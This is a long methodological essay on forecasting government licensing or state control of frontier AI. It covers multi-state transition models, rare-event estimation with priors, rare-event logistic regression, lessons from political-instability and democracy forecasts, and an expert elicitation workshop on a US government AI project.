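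A forecast question has to make clear whether it is about occupancy or first arrival. "Will the US be state-controlled on 31 December 2031?" is about occupancy, the regime on one date, while "Will the US become state-controlled by 31 December 2031?" is about first arrival. A survival curve can answer only the second question. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) explains that, for patients who pass through several stages of a disease, a single curve can show that some transition happened but not which state the patient is in now.

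The model also gives the average time an open country takes to reach state control for the first time, which is about 29 years in the example. Half of such countries get there within 21 years, but a minority take much longer and raise the average. Klimm found the same pattern for full autocracies, which took 84 years on average to become democratic, with a median of 69.

A yearly model misses any regime change that begins and ends between two checks. With checks every December, it would not record the American restrictions of June and July 2026. Monthly steps or continuous-time rates would fix this, as long as the model still applies the 90-day rule or whatever minimum duration the coding sheet sets.

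### Does the past matter?

The matrix assumes that only the current regime affects what happens next, which statisticians call the Markov assumption. It therefore gives a country that began licensing AI last month the same chance of ending licensing as one that has licensed AI for twenty years. Records of political regimes offer a rough check on this assumption.

Epstein, Bates and colleagues (2006), in *Democratic Transitions*, sorted 169 countries from 1960 to 2000 into autocracies, partial democracies and full democracies. From one year to the next, 97.3% of autocracies, 90.4% of partial democracies and 98.2% of full democracies stayed as they were. They also reported how many had changed category five years later. Multiplying their yearly table by itself should reproduce those figures if the past doesn't matter:

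| Starting category | Changed after five years, from the yearly table | Changed after five years, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 12% | about 11% |
| Partial democracy | 38% | almost 40% |
| Full democracy | 9% | 7% |

The match is close enough for a first model of political regimes, at least over five years. It doesn't show whether AI regimes behave the same way, and the probabilities certainly don't transfer. Epstein and colleagues found the middle category the least stable, whereas licensing is the most stable in the invented AI matrix. A licensing agency with a staff and a budget may well outlast a partial democracy, but nobody has the data to show this.

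Medical data often fail the test. In *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial of 1,022 heart-failure patients and added each patient's number of earlier hospital stays to the model. Each earlier stay was associated with a 24% higher rate of returning to hospital. A government that has restricted a model once may likewise find it easier to do so again, because the legal drafting is already done. The simplest repair is to split a state, for example into "open, never licensed" and "open again after a licence", and give each its own row. But each extra row needs its own evidence, and AI regimes have had only one clear transition, compared with 3,016 returns to hospital in the heart trial.

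### Time already spent in a regime

A model can also let the rates depend on how long the country has been in its current regime. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes this as a choice between two clocks. A Markov model can let the rates change with the calendar, for example after an election, while a semi-Markov model measures time from when the country entered its current regime.

Suppose that governments drop 20% of licensing requirements in the first year after introducing them, and 3% of the remaining ones in each later year (these numbers are invented and ignore moves to state control). Then 80% of the requirements would remain after one year and 71% after five. A model in which governments drop 5% every year would give 95% and 77%. The two models differ by 6 percentage points after five years but by 15 after one year, and the first year matters most to a developer who has just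 learned that it needs a licence.

The few AI cases so far look like the first pattern. On the loose count, one American licence lasted about four months and the other 26 days, while China's has lasted more than three years. But new licences may not be fragile in general. The United States may reverse its policies more easily than China does, and mixing countries can make the rate at which licences end fall with age even if no licence becomes safer. If half of all licences have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 2% chance, the overall rate is 26% in the first year, 18% in the second and 12% in the third, because the fragile licences tend to end first. A forecaster who applied the third-year rate to an American licence would be far too confident that it would last.

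### Rates that rise with indicators

Political signs and progress metrics can enter the model through a proportional-hazards formula, which multiplies a baseline rate:

$$\lambda_{ij}(t \mid Z) = \lambda_{ij,0}(t)\, e^{\beta_{ij} Z(t)}$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the rate of moving from regime $i$ to regime $j$, $\lambda_{ij,0}$ is the rate when the indicator is 0, $Z(t)$ is the indicator's value at time $t$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the strength of its effect on that move. With $\beta_{ij} = 0.69$, a rise in the indicator from 0 to 1 doubles the rate.

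Suppose the baseline rate of moves from open to licensed is 0.10 a year, and the rate doubles while a developer is withholding a model as too dangerous. The chance of a move within a year is then 9.5% if no model is withheld and 18.1% if one is withheld all year. If the developer withholds the model for the first six months and then releases it, the rate averages 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.15 over the year, and the chance is 13.9%. A likelihood ratio, by contrast, applies to a fixed window and doesn't reflect how long the model is withheld.

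The effects of several indicators multiply, so one that doubles the rate and another that triples it together raise it sixfold. This double-counts evidence if both indicators reflect the same fact. For example, if a developer assigns its model a high danger level and then withholds it, the withholding adds little or nothing to what forecasters learned from the danger level.

The forecaster also has to predict the indicators. A model in which task length drives licensing needs a forecast of task length for every year to 2031, with its own uncertainty. Klimm left national income out of his model for this reason, although he thought it might affect the rates.

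Each move needs its own $\beta$, because one indicator can speed up tightening and slow down loosening. Mixing up the two directions has caused real mistakes. Przeworski and three co-authors concluded in 2000 that rising income doesn't help dictatorships become democracies. Epstein and colleagues re-examined one of their regressions and found that the published p-value, 0.484, tested only whether income affected that move *differently* from the reverse move. The p-value for the effect itself was 0.004. (In a second regression, the same correction made an apparently significant effect disappear, so the dispute didn't end there.)

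### Several exits at once

An open regime can end in licensing or in state control, and whichever comes first removes the chance to go directly to the other. Survival analysts call these competing risks. If the two rates are constant at $a$ for licensing and $b$ for state control, the chance of leaving for state control within $t$ years, without a licence first, is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}\left(1 - e^{-(a+b)t}\right)$$

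With assumed annual rates of 0.10 for licensing ($a$) and 0.02 for state control, the chance of a direct move to state control within five years is 7.5%. If Congress becomes much keener on licensing and $a$ rises to 0.30, that chance falls to 5.0%. The government is just as willing to take control as before, but licensing is more likely to happen first.

Schmeller and colleagues encountered this in the heart trial. Patients who received extra care were first admitted to hospital later than the others, and their estimated chance of dying without first being admitted was slightly higher. The extra care hadn't visibly changed the rate of such deaths, and overall survival was better with it. Similarly, a fall in the forecast chance of a direct takeover doesn't mean that state control is less likely overall if the path through licensing has become more likely. The forecaster needs the full matrix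 to see whether the total chance has gone up or down.

### When one country's move changes another's

So far the model ignores how countries influence each other. Gleditsch and Ward, in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, found that an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy in any one year was below 1.5% overall, but above 10% where most countries within 500 km were democracies. Brinks and Coppedge, in *Diffusion is No Illusion*, warn that many earlier studies couldn't tell whether neighbouring countries influenced each other or just had similar conditions.

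Policies can spread at very different speeds. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) cites research finding that laws protecting soil, air and water took four to five decades to spread across the richer countries and eastern Europe. Pandemic declarations spread far faster in early 2020, but only about half of the world's countries made one.

For AI, the strongest reason to expect a link is mutual suspicion. The Cairo Review argues that Washington and Beijing each interpret the other's growing control over laboratories as evidence of a military project, which then justifies more control at home. To see what a link does to a forecast, take two open countries that each start licensing at a rate of 0.10 a year, and assume that once one has done so, the other's rate rises to 0.30. There are no reversals. The chance that both have licensed within five years is

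$$\int_0^5 0.2\,e^{-0.2s}\left(1 - e^{-0.3(5-s)}\right)ds \approx 0.34$$

The first part of the integral covers the time $s$ when one of the two countries moves, and the part in brackets is the chance that the other follows in the time left. Two separate models, each with a rate of 0.10, would give each country a 39% chance of moving. Multiplying these would give a 15% chance that both move, less than half the right answer.

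Some of that gap arises because the link also raises each country's own chance, from 39% to 49%. But even a forecaster who used the correct 49% for each country would get only 24% by multiplying. Multiplying is valid only if the two countries' moves are independent, and here one country's move triples the other's rate.

A shared cause has the same effect even if the two governments ignore each other. Suppose a serious AI incident happens in one year in five, and each country has a 40% chance of introducing licensing in such a year and a 2.5% chance in any other. Each country's average chance is then 10% a year. Modelling the countries separately gives a 1% chance that both introduce licensing in the same year, but the true chance is 3.25%.

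A restriction in one country can also make restriction in another less likely. If American restrictions push foreign customers towards open Chinese models, as The Cairo Review expects, Beijing may have a reason to keep those models open, and modelling the two countries separately would then overstate the chance that both restrict. Other governments may respond by building AI themselves rather than licensing its development. Researchers at the University of Surrey point to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States would deny others its GPS signal led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. Since a state project doesn't by itself end an open regime, the forecaster has to decide first which transition rate a foreign restriction changes, and then by how much.

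Modelling the United States, China and the EU jointly would take 27 combined states and 702 possible moves between them, too many to estimate from so little data. *Simulating the Evolution of Global Democracy Levels* (Carlsen and Hegre, 2007) takes a more practical approach. It uses one equation for regime changes, with the state of neighbouring countries as an input, and simulates many countries side by side. For AI, "another major power already licenses" could be one of the indicators in the proportional-hazards formula. Forecasters could then simulate the three jurisdictions side by side thousands of times and count how often two or more of them tighten together.

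The same approach could link state policy to federal policy in the United States. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) fitted growth curves to the spread of policies among states, and the curves gave roughly the right year of federal action for several well-known policies. That result covers only policies on which the federal government did act, so it can help estimate when Congress might follow California and New York, but not whether it will.

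### Do restrictions leave something behind?

Leicht writes that American moves towards control of AI "often get half-reverted", but that "something usually sticks" and the direction stays the same. In a model, this is a claim about unequal rates and unequal steps. If $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{down}}$ are the yearly rates of tightening and loosening, and $m_{\text{up}}$ and $m_{\text{down}}$ are the average sizes of those moves on the 0-to-4 scale, then the average drift is

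$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\, m_{\text{up}} - \lambda_{\text{down}}\, m_{\text{down}}$$

Leicht's argument requires this number to be positive. Governments could loosen as often as they tighten and still drift towards control if each tightening moves up two levels and each loosening moves down one. The scale only ranks the levels, so the sizes of moves are a rough summary.

The three-state matrix can't test Leicht's claim because it doesn't show partial reversals. On the loose count, the United States moved from open to licensed in June 2026 and back to open in July, which looks like a complete return. On the 0-to-4 scale, the practice entry rose to 3 and then fell to at least 2, which is the partial reversal Leicht describes.

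Some details support him. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned for everyone, but Mythos 5 only for selected American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic had already chosen to limit access to an earlier Mythos model, so the new element is the government's approval of the list. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) added that nobody yet knew when allied countries would get the models. The legal theory may outlast the directive too. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* discusses the idea that giving a foreign national access to a model is a "deemed export" even if both are inside the United States. This reading of current law is disputed, but officials could use it again.

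The White House denies that anything of the kind remains. In the newsletter *The Access List*, okhodjaev relays a CNBC report that a spokesperson said, after the wider release of GPT-5.6, that no permission was required and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. The earlier American cases don't support Leicht either. The government fully withdrew both the 2023 reporting duty and the 2025 export rule at the federal level, so something remained in one of three federal cases. Both withdrawals followed a change of president, which suggests that the loosening rate depends heavily on elections.

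Leicht names encryption as an exception, a technology that modern states failed to lock down. On the coding sheet, it fits his claim about half-reversals quite well, because publishers of source code still had to notify the government after it dropped the licence requirement.

Repeated moves in the same direction are also weaker evidence than they seem. In 2023 the American entry for frontier models was at or near 0, and from 0 it can only go up. Even if tightening and loosening were equally easy, the first few years would show mostly tightening. In the invented matrix, an open country is twice as likely to become licensed as a licensed one is to become open, but in the long run there are twice as many licensed countries as open ones, so equal numbers move each way. A fair comparison divides the number of loosenings by the years when loosening was possible, and the number of tightenings by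 the years when tightening was possible.

If the rates really are unequal, a small difference has large effects. Suppose a country on the 0-to-4 scale has a 30% chance each year of moving up one level and a 15% chance of moving down one, whenever the move is possible. In the long run, each level is twice as common as the one below it, and the country spends 77% of its time at levels 3 and 4. With equal chances, it would spend 40% there.

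Leicht also argues that state control could become stable, because a government with the best AI could use it to watch rival developers, monitor chips and widen its lead. In the model, this means that the rate of leaving state control falls the longer state control lasts. The coding sheet lists no country with state-controlled frontier AI, so there is no data to test this part of his argument.

To test Leicht's claim about half-reversals, researchers would need a list of restrictions on AI and comparable technologies, chosen without regard to how they ended. For each restriction, they would record the level of control beforehand, at its peak, and one, two and five years later, both in law and in practice. They would also record how many years each country spent at each level, including years without change. If Leicht is right, most restrictions will leave controls tighter than they were before,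 and loosening will be rarer than tightening relative to the number of years in which each could have happened. If 70% of restrictions do leave controls tighter, researchers would need nearly 50 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the share is above half.

The follow-up has to be long, because a restriction that is half reversed after one year may be fully reversed after four. Coders will also notice tightening more easily than loosening, because companies protest new restrictions, while an official can stop asking for early access without announcing it. The entry may then stay at 3 for years after the practice has ended.

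## How to estimate rates from very few changes

The rates in the three-state matrix were invented. A forecaster can estimate them by dividing the number of transitions by the number of country-years in which they could have happened (a country-year is one country observed for one year). For instance, two transitions in 40 country-years give a rate of 0.05 a year. For frontier AI, the strict count has one transition and the loose count has three.

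### Ten country-years without a transition

Suppose forecasters have watched open regimes for ten country-years and seen no transition. Simple division gives a rate of zero. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there. That argument fails because a record can easily be empty even when the risk is real. If the true rate is 0.10 per country-year, the chance of seeing no transition in ten country-years is $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

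As Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't help either. It calculates the margin of error from the observed share of events, so with no events the margin is also zero.

The rule of three gives an upper bound instead. It finds the rate at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{2.996}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

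For ten country-years, the bound is about 0.3 a year. At that rate, the chance of a transition is 26% in one year and 78% in five, so the record rules out very little. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, but only for groups of more than 30 patients, because it overshoots in smaller ones. After ten operations without a complication, it gives a maximum risk of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. A yearly rate doesn't have this problem, because time can be divided as finely as we like.

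The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such figures compounds their pessimism. For example, if ten country-years contain no licence for training, for open weights or for API access, the rate for each kind of licence has an upper bound of 0.3 a year. Adding the three bounds gives 0.9, but the bound for all three kinds together is still 0.3, because the same ten country-years contain no licence of any kind.

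### The gamma-Poisson estimate

To get an estimate rather than a bound, a forecaster has to say which rates seemed plausible before looking at the record. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to do this:

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda}$$

The shape $a$ acts roughly like a count of earlier transitions, and the exposure $b$ like the number of country-years over which they were counted. The prior's mean rate is $a/b$ when $b > 0$.

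If transitions arrive independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of $k$ of them in $T$ years follows a Poisson distribution, which is proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda T}$. Multiplying this by the prior gives

$$p(\lambda \mid k, T) \propto \lambda^{a+k-1} e^{-(b+T)\lambda}$$

This is another gamma distribution, with shape $a+k$ and exposure $b+T$. The observed transitions and years have simply been added to the imagined ones.

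For a known rate, the chance of no transition in the next $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over the updated distribution gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, p(\lambda \mid k, T)\, d\lambda = \left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+t}\right)^{a+k}$$

so the chance of at least one transition is

$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+t}\right)^{a+k}$$

The table applies the formula to the next five years, after ten country-years with either no transition or one. All the inputs are illustrative.

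| Prior $(a, b)$ | What it assumes | No transition seen | One transition seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | Almost nothing | 18% | 46% |
| (1, 1) | One transition in one country-year | 31% | 53% |
| (3, 100) | Three transitions in 100 country-years | 12% | 16% |

The second prior matches Laplace's rule of succession for an event that has never happened. After $T$ years without the event, the rule gives it a chance of $1/(T+2)$ in the next year. Before any data, the chance is 50%, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that this typically overstates the chance of unprecedented events. The starting chance also depends on the time unit, and applying the rule month by month gives a 92% chance for the first year. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a version that avoids this dependence. With no events so far, it gives a chance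 of $t/(T+t)$ for the next $t$ years, or 33% in this example, which is what the gamma-Poisson formula gives for a prior of (1, 0).

The third prior is a strong assumption, although it looks cautious. It puts the yearly rate between about 0.006 and 0.072 with 95% probability, and gives only a 0.3% chance that the rate is above 0.10. A forecaster who borrows three transitions in 100 country-years from older technologies is therefore assuming that AI almost certainly resembles those technologies. Dividing both numbers by ten, to (0.3, 10), keeps the average rate at 0.03 but gives the history less weight. The forecast is then 6% with no transition and 25% with one.

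With a vague prior, the formula gives 18% to any event that hasn't occurred in ten country-years, whether a licensing law, a state takeover or a total ban on computers. The probabilities of ten such events would add up to 180%, but if the events are mutually exclusive, the total can't exceed 100%. A licensing law and a ban on computers have the same record, so only the prior can make the law more likely than the ban.

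### One disputed event

With the first prior, changing the count from zero to one raises the forecast from 18% to 46%. Using the second prior instead changes the forecast by 13 percentage points if the count is zero, and by 7 if it is one. Refinements to the model often matter even less. In the earlier example of repealed licences, replacing a constant rate with one that falls over time changed the five-year result by 6 points. A forecaster with one disputed case should therefore spend the next day on the documents about that case rather than on the model.

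Under the third prior, the forecast still depends on disputed cases, although one event moves it only from 12% to 16%. The formula depends on $a+k$, so finding a fourth transition among the 100 older country-years would raise the forecast by just as much, and a large historical dataset has disputed cases of its own.

When the doubt is about a fact, such as whether developers still needed clearance after 90 days, the forecaster can weight the two results by their probabilities. If there is a 40% chance that the event met the definition, the first prior gives $0.4 \times 46\% + 0.6 \times 18\%$, or about 29%. Averaging is a mistake when people disagree about the definition itself, because a looser definition also makes future events more likely to count. Each definition then needs its own question and forecast.

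The starting date can matter as much as the count. If the record started earlier and included 20 country-years without a change instead of ten, the first prior would give 11% instead of 18%. Those earlier years belong in the record only if a government could plausibly have licensed frontier AI at the time, because years in which nobody had built anything worth licensing are little evidence about the future. China contributes only the months before August 2023, when it left the open regime.

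### Why ten country-years are worth less than ten

The calculations so far treat each country-year as a separate test, but a country that didn't license AI in 2024 probably had the same government, laws and companies in 2025. Suppose the ten country-years come from two countries watched for five years each, and the correlation between years in the same country is 0.5 (an assumption). A standard correction for the average across countries is

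$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 3.3$$

where $m$ is the number of years per country and $\rho$ the correlation. The ten country-years are then worth about three independent ones, and the rule-of-three bound rises from 0.3 to 0.9 a year.

Different countries aren't independent either, since they face the same new models and copy each other's laws. Even without copying, they may share an unknown rate. With the first prior and no transition so far, each of three countries has an 18% chance of a transition within five years. Treating them as independent gives a 46% chance of at least one transition. If they share one rate, the formula should use 15 future country-years, which gives 37%. This is lower because, if the shared rate is low, all three countries will probably have no transition.

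The risk of a transition also differs from year to year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that the rule treats events as independent, although advancing technology presumably makes some of them more likely over time. If a country has had four years without a transition and its transition rate doubles every year, the first prior gives a 30% chance of a transition in the fifth year, compared with 11% if the rate is constant. The chance is higher with doubling because, in units of the first year's risk, the first four years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, or 15, and the fifth year alone adds 16.

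### Regression with rare events

Logistic regression estimates how the chance of an event depends on several indicators. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that the ordinary version can sharply underestimate the chance of events such as wars and vetoes, which are dozens to thousands of times rarer than non-events. They recommended corrections that can change the estimated risks by as much as some effects earlier researchers had reported.

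One correction is for the way researchers collect data. It is cheaper to study every event and only a sample of the quiet cases, but events are then far too common in the dataset. If $\bar y$ is the share of events in the sample and $\tau$ the share in the world, the researcher divides the predicted odds by

$$\frac{1-\tau}{\tau} \times \frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}$$

If a quarter of the sampled cases are events, but only 1.9% of cases in the world are, the predicted odds must be divided by about 17. A predicted chance of 50% in the sample then corresponds to a real chance of about 5.5%. Forecasters who skip this correction will raise the alarm far too often.

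With only one transition, regression has a more basic problem, called separation. Suppose a developer was withholding a dangerous model in two of ten country-years, and the only transition came in one of those two. Ordinary logistic regression then estimates that withholding has an infinitely large effect, because no transition occurred in the other eight.

Penalised estimation keeps the effect finite by penalising extreme coefficients. In this example, the best-known version, Firth's method, is equivalent to adding half a case to each of the four combinations of sign and outcome. The estimated odds of a transition are then 17 times as high with the sign as without it. But the 95% interval for this ratio runs from roughly 0.4 to 650, so the sign might make a transition less likely. Allison notes in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the penalty adds almost no computing time and that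 one could make a case for always using it.

The penalty can make predicted probabilities too high, which matters when the forecaster wants a probability and not just the direction of an effect. The penalised model gives a 50% chance of a transition in years with the sign and 5.6% in years without it. The average across the ten years is 14%, but a transition occurred in only 10% of them. R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* suggests fitting the model with Firth's method and then adjusting its predicted probabilities with King and Zeng's formula. Neither step makes up for the lack of data. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per estimated coefficient, and AI regimes don't have enough events for even one.

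### Borrowing from other countries and technologies

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating every country separately and pretending that they all have the same rate. Each country gets its own rate, but the model assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates towards the group average. If that distribution is a gamma with parameters $a$ and $b$, the estimate for country $i$ is

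$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{a + k_i}{b + T_i} = \frac{T_i}{b+T_i} \cdot \frac{k_i}{T_i} + \frac{b}{b+T_i} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

The first term contains the country's own record and the second contains the group average. Suppose a country has had one transition in four years, a rate of 0.25 per year, and the group average is 0.03. With $b = 100$, the country's own record gets less than 4% of the weight and the estimate is 0.038. With $b = 10$, it gets 29% and the estimate is 0.093.

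The value of $b$ describes how similar the countries or technologies are. The model can estimate it from a large dataset, but three jurisdictions are far too few. Adding atomic energy, encryption and railways would help only if they came from a list that also includes technologies that never changed regime. Even then, the estimate would depend on the assumption that AI's rate comes from the same distribution as theirs. If AI is an outlier, partial pooling will pull its estimate in the wrong direction.

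It takes less work to run the calculation with several defensible priors and publish every result. In the example above, the results range from 12% to 31% with no transition and from 16% to 53% with one. A single figure would hide how much the result depends on the forecaster's assumptions, although readers may find such a wide range unsatisfying.

### Forecasts of political instability

Political scientists have tried to forecast rare changes of regime for decades, with much more data. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force forecasts civil wars, state collapse and sudden moves away from democracy. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes its best-known model and reports 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, or 1.9%.

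The researchers borrowed a method from medical studies that compare people who have had a heart attack with similar people who haven't. For each of the 117 episodes with usable earlier data, they randomly picked three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared the countries' conditions two years before the outbreak. To check that the random choice didn't determine the result, they repeated the comparison with three sets of stable countries.

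The final model used only four variables: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. It correctly classified just over 80% of both the outbreaks and the stable cases. Neural networks did not do substantially better.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested how the model would have performed from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to estimate its coefficients each year. Of 21 outbreaks, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years before:

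| | Outbreak followed | No outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| In the riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Not in the riskiest fifth | 3 | 992 |

The model was right in 81% of these country-years, but always predicting stability would have been right in 98%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. The likelihood ratio is more informative. Countries were about 4.5 times as likely to be ranked in the riskiest fifth before an outbreak as at other times. Those in that fifth had a 7.2% chance of an outbreak, compared with 1.7% overall. The ranking is useful for deciding which countries to watch, but about 13 of every 14 warnings were false alarms.

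The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, which covered most of the test period. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power peaked in those same years and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline, and Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The task force has been moving towards Bayesian methods, which include the gamma-Poisson estimate, according to slides by the consultancy Parus Analytics.

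### Forecasts of democratic decline

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. Its forecasting project, introduced in *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019), estimates the chance that a country will drop at least one category within two years. The average chance is about 4%.

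V-Dem's *V-Forecast* covers 169 countries and uses more than 400 variables and over 7,000 country-years of data since 1970. It averages the results of three machine-learning models, including a penalised logistic regression. To test it, the researchers trained the models on data up to 2009, forecast 2011 and 2012, then added another year of data and repeated the exercise.

They report two scores. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen country that declined had received a higher risk estimate than one that didn't, which was 0.85, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The second is the share of warnings that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, which was 0.45, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. The second score is more informative for rare events, because a model can rank countries well and still raise many false alarms.

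The forecast probabilities are modest. V-Dem's *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* gave Nicaragua a 10% chance of becoming a closed autocracy in 2019 or 2020, two and a half times the average risk of a decline. V-Dem acknowledges that the models' complexity makes it hard to say which variables produced a given estimate.

Even V-Dem has trouble with borderline cases. Its 2025 report put 17 countries in a "grey zone" between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy, according to Democracy Without Borders. Albania was one of them, and Democracy Without Borders reported in 2026 that V-Dem's next report moved it into electoral autocracy. A small change in a borderline country can therefore enter the data as a full transition. A dataset of AI regimes should publish a similar list of borderline cases, with the United States in June 2026 as the first entry.

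### What carries over to AI

Forecasters can't use rates of regime change as rates for AI policy. A 4% chance of democratic decline, for example, is not evidence of how often governments license AI. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* also draws on more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years, far more evidence than exists for AI policy. Even dozens of cases can leave an effect very uncertain. Using 49 sudden regime changes, Goldstone and colleagues estimated that the odds of a breakdown were 157 times as high in factional partial democracies as in full autocracies, with a 95% interval from 21 to 1,164.

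The matched design doesn't transfer well either. It required each stable country to have been stable for seven years in a row, which is longer than the whole record of AI regimes since 2023. Matching by year would also prevent forecasters from measuring the effect that interests them most, which is whether AI progress makes licensing more likely. China, the United States and the EU all faced roughly the same worldwide level of AI progress in August 2023, so comparing them in that month can't show this effect.

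Some of the methods carry over. Both programmes defined the event in advance, tested their forecasts on later years and reported the results. The task force also merged events in the same country if fewer than five years separated them, so that one long crisis didn't count several times. Under that rule, the two disputed American transitions of January 2025 and June 2026 would count as one, and the loose count would fall from three to two.

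Long forecasts need particular caution. *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (Cincotta, 2021) reviews forecasts for 2010 to 2020 that Cincotta helped make using a simple statistical model and population projections. They performed well overall, but overestimated liberalisation in a decade when democracy mostly declined. A forecast about AI based on the years since 2023 could be wrong in a similar way if politics turned against regulation, or much more strongly towards it.

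### When to stop estimating

More modelling is worthwhile only while it could change a decision. Suppose a developer will hire a licensing team if the chance of a licence within five years is above 10%. The figures in the table of three priors range from 12% to 53%, so the developer can hire the team without settling the disputed case or choosing a prior. However, the discounted prior of (0.3, 10) gives 6% if there has been no transition, so a developer who finds that prior convincing would still need to settle the case. If the developer's threshold is 25%, the first prior gives a figure above or below it depending on whether the disputed event counts. The forecaster should then report both figures, explain which fact determines the right one and say when that fact might become public.

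These methods are even less useful for forecasting state control of frontier AI. The strict count gives evidence about only one of the six possible moves in the three-state matrix, from open to licensed. It contains no state takeovers, so a forecast of one would come almost entirely from the prior. Scenarios are more useful here. One could describe a takeover during a war with China, and another a slow build-up of defence contracts until officials decide which models a laboratory trains. Each should specify the first public sign, the legal power the government would use and the decisions a developer would lose. If the forecaster has evidence about the chance of a war, they can give it a probability and keep the chance of a takeover given a war as a range.

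## How to use expert judgement and prediction markets

No government has taken over frontier AI yet, so any probability of a takeover depends on judgement. A forecaster can ask several well-chosen people a precise question or look up the event's price on a prediction market. For the United States, published estimates range from about 10% to 78%, mainly because they describe different events.

### Eleven people and three hours

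The most careful exercise so far is the workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. It followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method. In Delphi, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and work towards a consensus, but IDEA lets them go on disagreeing. The organisers thought that experts were unlikely to agree on this subject and that a forced consensus would give a false sense of certainty.

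The organisers drafted the questions and revised them after several rounds of comments. Then they listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose experience included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two AI companies. The organisers wanted both groups because the best forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions up to a year ahead but seldom know in detail how the government works.

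The online workshop lasted three hours:

1. A professional forecaster trained the participants. For practice, they guessed what probability the forecasting website Metaculus gave to events such as Iran having a nuclear weapon before 2026.
2. Each participant privately entered a probability, a 90% interval and reasons for every question.
3. The organisers showed everyone's answers to the whole group under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
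4. Participants received the data on 35 past innovations and the statistical tool.
5. A facilitator from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, led a discussion of the disagreements.
6. Participants entered their final estimates.
7. The organisers averaged the eleven probabilities, and separately averaged the lower and upper ends of the intervals.

Collecting first estimates privately stops a confident or senior person from setting the number for everyone else. Showing participants the data afterwards helps show how much it changes their minds. But here they saw one another's answers at almost the same time as the data, so only their written comments can distinguish the effect of the data from the effect of the other answers.

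A 90% interval around the probability of a single event is hard to interpret. The organisers told participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give the range in which they were 90% sure that person's answer would fall.

### What they forecast

On average, the participants gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10, assuming that somebody in the US builds one by the end of 2035. Their average interval ran from 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, so the result depends partly on the mix of participants. With three forecasters and eight experts, and the same average for each group, the overall average would have been about 37%.

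Participants also divided the 34% among the five forms of project:

| Form of project | Average forecast | Main reason for | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% | Officials won't want to pick one winner | Rival companies work together badly |
| Private contractor | 9% | Companies would gain money and legal protection | It means picking a winner |
| Government lab | 4% | Officials could ban private work and hire the staff | Government labs are far behind |
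| Nationalisation | 4% | A sudden disaster | Public opinion and lobbying |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A military rival gets ahead | Public opinion and lobbying |

If the government led the project, participants gave an average 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying this by the average chance of a government-led project gives about 16% for a military or intelligence project, again assuming that AIR-10 arrives in the US by 2035. Several participants at first overlooked that the 46% question assumed a government-led project, which made their early answers invalid, so it is worth going through each condition aloud, even with professionals.

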